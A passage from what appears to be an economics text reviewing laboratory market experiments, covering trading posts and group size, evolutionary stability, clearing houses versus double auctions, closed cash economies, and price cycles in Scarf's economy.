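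For both types of subject, average bids were higher in each of the three sessions with groups of 20 than in any of the three with groups of 4. If group size made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in twenty for each type, which is about as strong as the evidence from six sessions can be. However, the experiment can't show whether the large groups were at the Nash equilibrium or the competitive one, because the two bids are only 5 units apart and a subject who bids 130 when everyone else bids 125 loses only about 5 cents out of $13.67.

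Results also differed widely between sessions, which the averages don't show. In one session with 20 people, the first type bid 130 on average and the second 119, so the first type earned about a sixth less than in the Nash equilibrium. If each of the first type's ten members had bid 100 against the same bids from the other side, they would have earned about $16.64 each instead of $11.65. But none of them could gain much by cutting their bid alone, and they didn't manage to cut their bids together.

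The rules also removed much of the complexity of trading posts. Subjects could bid only one of the two goods, so they couldn't make wash sales, which create most of the extra equilibria. There was only one post, so prices couldn't differ between posts.

### An explanation from evolution

Duffy and colleagues compare a trader's earnings with those of other people of her type, whereas the test for Nash equilibrium is whether she could earn more by acting differently. Suppose everyone of a type behaves alike, and then at most one person of each type switches to different behaviour. The original behaviour is stable if no switcher earns more than the people of the same type who didn't switch. They call this a strong evolutionarily stable strategy, and also use an approximate version that allows switchers a small advantage.

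The no-trade outcome fails this test. If one person of each type bids 95 units while the rest do not trade, the two who trade earn $11.58 each and the others 20 cents. A person who switched alone would lose, so the result depends on the test allowing one person of each type to switch. Duffy and colleagues assume that the pair plays the trading equilibrium of a two-person market. That equilibrium doesn't exist, but the argument works with any exchange that benefits both. Matros and Temzelides (2004), in *Evolution and Walrasian Behavior in Market Games*, had already made a similar argument for economies with many goods.

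The explanation works less well for the amounts people trade. Suppose that in a group of 4, where everyone bids 95, one subject raises her bid to 130. Her payoff falls from $11.58 to $10.04, so she would not do this in a Nash equilibrium. But the higher total bid also makes the good more expensive for the other person of her type, whose payoff falls to $8.55, so she still earns more than he does. People who copied the more successful person would therefore raise their bids towards the competitive 130.

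By the same measure, the competitive outcome is far more stable than the Nash equilibrium in small groups. A switcher can get ahead of others of the same type by at most 0.01% of the competitive payoff when everyone bids 130, but by 33% of the equilibrium payoff when everyone bids 95. Yet the groups of 4 stayed close to 95. Duffy and colleagues count this as consistent with their theory by allowing a 33% advantage, which is not small. In groups of 20 that advantage is only 0.45%, and the two predictions are almost the same.

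Relative success can explain why markets open, but not why small groups held back. The subjects saw their own results and the group's total bids, but not other people's payoffs, so they probably learned from how their own payoffs changed. Learning this way leads towards the Nash equilibrium.

### Naming quantities or naming prices

Theory predicts very different outcomes under trading posts and limit orders when there are few traders, and experimenters have compared such rules directly. Friedman and Ostroy (1995), in *Competitivity in Auction Markets*, tested double auctions, a clearing house that matches all orders at once, and a clearing house where traders name only quantities. They correctly predicted highly noncompetitive outcomes under the quantities-only rule. Their theory is that traders who know only their own values come to act as if they knew everyone's, and so end up at the full-information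 Nash equilibrium.

Martinelli and colleagues tested this idea with the smallest markets in which it implies competitive prices. They adapted Dubey's game, in which traders pay or receive the prices they name, to goods that come in whole units. They proved that if competitive traders would exchange at least two units, and two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price, then every equilibrium with trade is competitive.

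The 240 subjects traded in groups of two buyers and two sellers for 20 rounds, knowing only their own values or costs. The buyers' two highest values were 32 and 19, and the sellers' two lowest costs were 2 and 15, so two units should trade at a price between 15 and 19, for a total gain of 34. In half of the treatments, each seller had one of the two low-cost units. In the other half, one seller had both, which adds equilibria in which that seller sells only one unit, at a price between 19 and 30, and efficiency is 88%. Subjects earned $11.25 on average, including a $5 show-up fee. The table covers the last ten rounds.

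| Trading rule | Who has the cheap units | Average price | Units traded, relative to competitive number | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | Both sellers | 15.73 | 59% | 69% |
| Clearing house | One seller | 15.78 | 52% | 72% |
| Double auction | Both sellers | 16.89 | 80% | 89% |
| Double auction | One seller | 18.18 | 57% | 75% |

All four average prices are in the competitive range, but people traded too little everywhere. Under the clearing house, four people made little more than one trade per round instead of two. A single trade between the best buyer and the best seller would have been 88% efficient, so an average of 69% means that in some rounds the wrong people traded or nobody did. Traders who pay what they bid have a reason to bid cautiously, and those who don't know each other's values can easily be too cautious.

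The double auction did better because people can see each other's offers and improve their own within a round. But the gap narrowed, and Martinelli and colleagues found that the two were close by the last rounds. The seller with both low-cost units reduced trade under the double auction but gained no significant advantage under the clearing house, perhaps because he had not learned enough about the buyers to use his market power.

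These results support the claim that price competition between two traders on each side brings prices into the competitive range, but they don't show that it quickly leads to the competitive trades. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every round played by the same four people as independent evidence.

### Closed economies with cash

In most of these experiments, the experimenter gives buyers their money, so they don't have to sell anything first. Huber, Shubik and Sunder (2010), in *Three minimal market institutions with human and algorithmic agents*, studied closed economies with a limited amount of cash, where one person's spending is another's income. They compared three trading rules with both human and computer traders: a trading post where people must sell everything they own, a trading post where they choose how much to sell and bid, and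 a double auction.

Most but not all outcomes were near the competitive equilibrium or the Nash equilibrium. Outcomes moved closer to the competitive equilibrium with more players, as the replication theorem predicts. But in the double auctions, prices and allocations stayed away from the competitive levels, and the three rules led to different paths over time.

The double auction works best for one good with outside money, but it did not reliably produce the competitive outcome once income depended on other people's spending, so Smith's results may not generalise to such economies. It failed even though it seems well suited to an economy with little cash, because traders can sell first and then spend the revenue, which they can't do at a trading post.

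### Several goods whose prices chase each other

Income effects also make prices circle in Scarf's economy, where people want goods only in pairs. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, Anderson and colleagues found both the orbits already described and convergence in versions of the economy for which tâtonnement theory predicts it.

Goeree and Lindsay (2016), in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, repeated the unstable case and added a different trading rule. Their 180 subjects traded in 12 groups of 15, each with five people of each of three types. In each period, the first type started with 10 units of good A, the second with 20 units of good B, and the third with 400 units of cash, which people also valued as a good. The competitive prices were 40 for A and 20 for B. Subjects traded for up to 15 paid periods of four minutes and earned 48.74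 Swiss francs on average, including a show-up fee of 10.

Six groups traded in double auctions. In every group, prices circled the equilibrium in the direction that tâtonnement theory predicts. Prices moved with excess demand from one period to the next, with no significant pull towards the equilibrium.

People traded at these prices, unlike in the auctioneer's world. Goeree and Lindsay explain the cycles with a simple model in which traders take the last period's prices as given and exchange goods until one side has what it wants. The other side is left with goods it can't use, and this surplus moves the price for the next period. Since everyone starts each period with the same endowment, past trades don't change the equilibrium, and the cycle can continue.

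Efficiency averaged 77%. In the model, efficiency is 67% even when prices are completely wrong, so the subjects achieved only 31% of the possible gains above that floor. Owners of A received 51% of the gains and owners of B 21%. Owners of A had the hardest task, because they had to sell A for cash before they could buy B, and they sometimes ended up with cash they couldn't use.

Mandel and Gintis's 3,000 simulated traders did reach the equilibrium in an economy with the same competitive prices. When groups of 15 people traded for an hour, prices showed no sign of settling in 15 periods, but these sessions can't show whether they eventually would.

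The other six groups used what Goeree and Lindsay call a schedule market. Each person filled in a table showing how much they would buy of the good they lacked at each of a range of prices, and a computer found the prices at which all the goods cleared. Prices were close to the equilibrium from the start and averaged 40.6 for A and 22.2 for B. Efficiency was 95%, and each type received about a third of the gains.

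Two features of the design help to explain this success. The software required demand to fall and spending to rise as the price rose. Goeree and Lindsay proved that, under these restrictions, a trader in Scarf's economy can never do better than to report what she would buy if she took prices as given. In other economies this holds only approximately, when there are many traders. The software also let each person ask for only one good, chosen in advance to suit their type.

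The schedule market therefore stabilised prices by reintroducing a central operator, who collects everyone's demand and computes the clearing prices before anybody trades. Unlike the textbook auctioneer, this operator gives traders a reason to report their demand honestly, at least in the economy for which Goeree and Lindsay designed the market.
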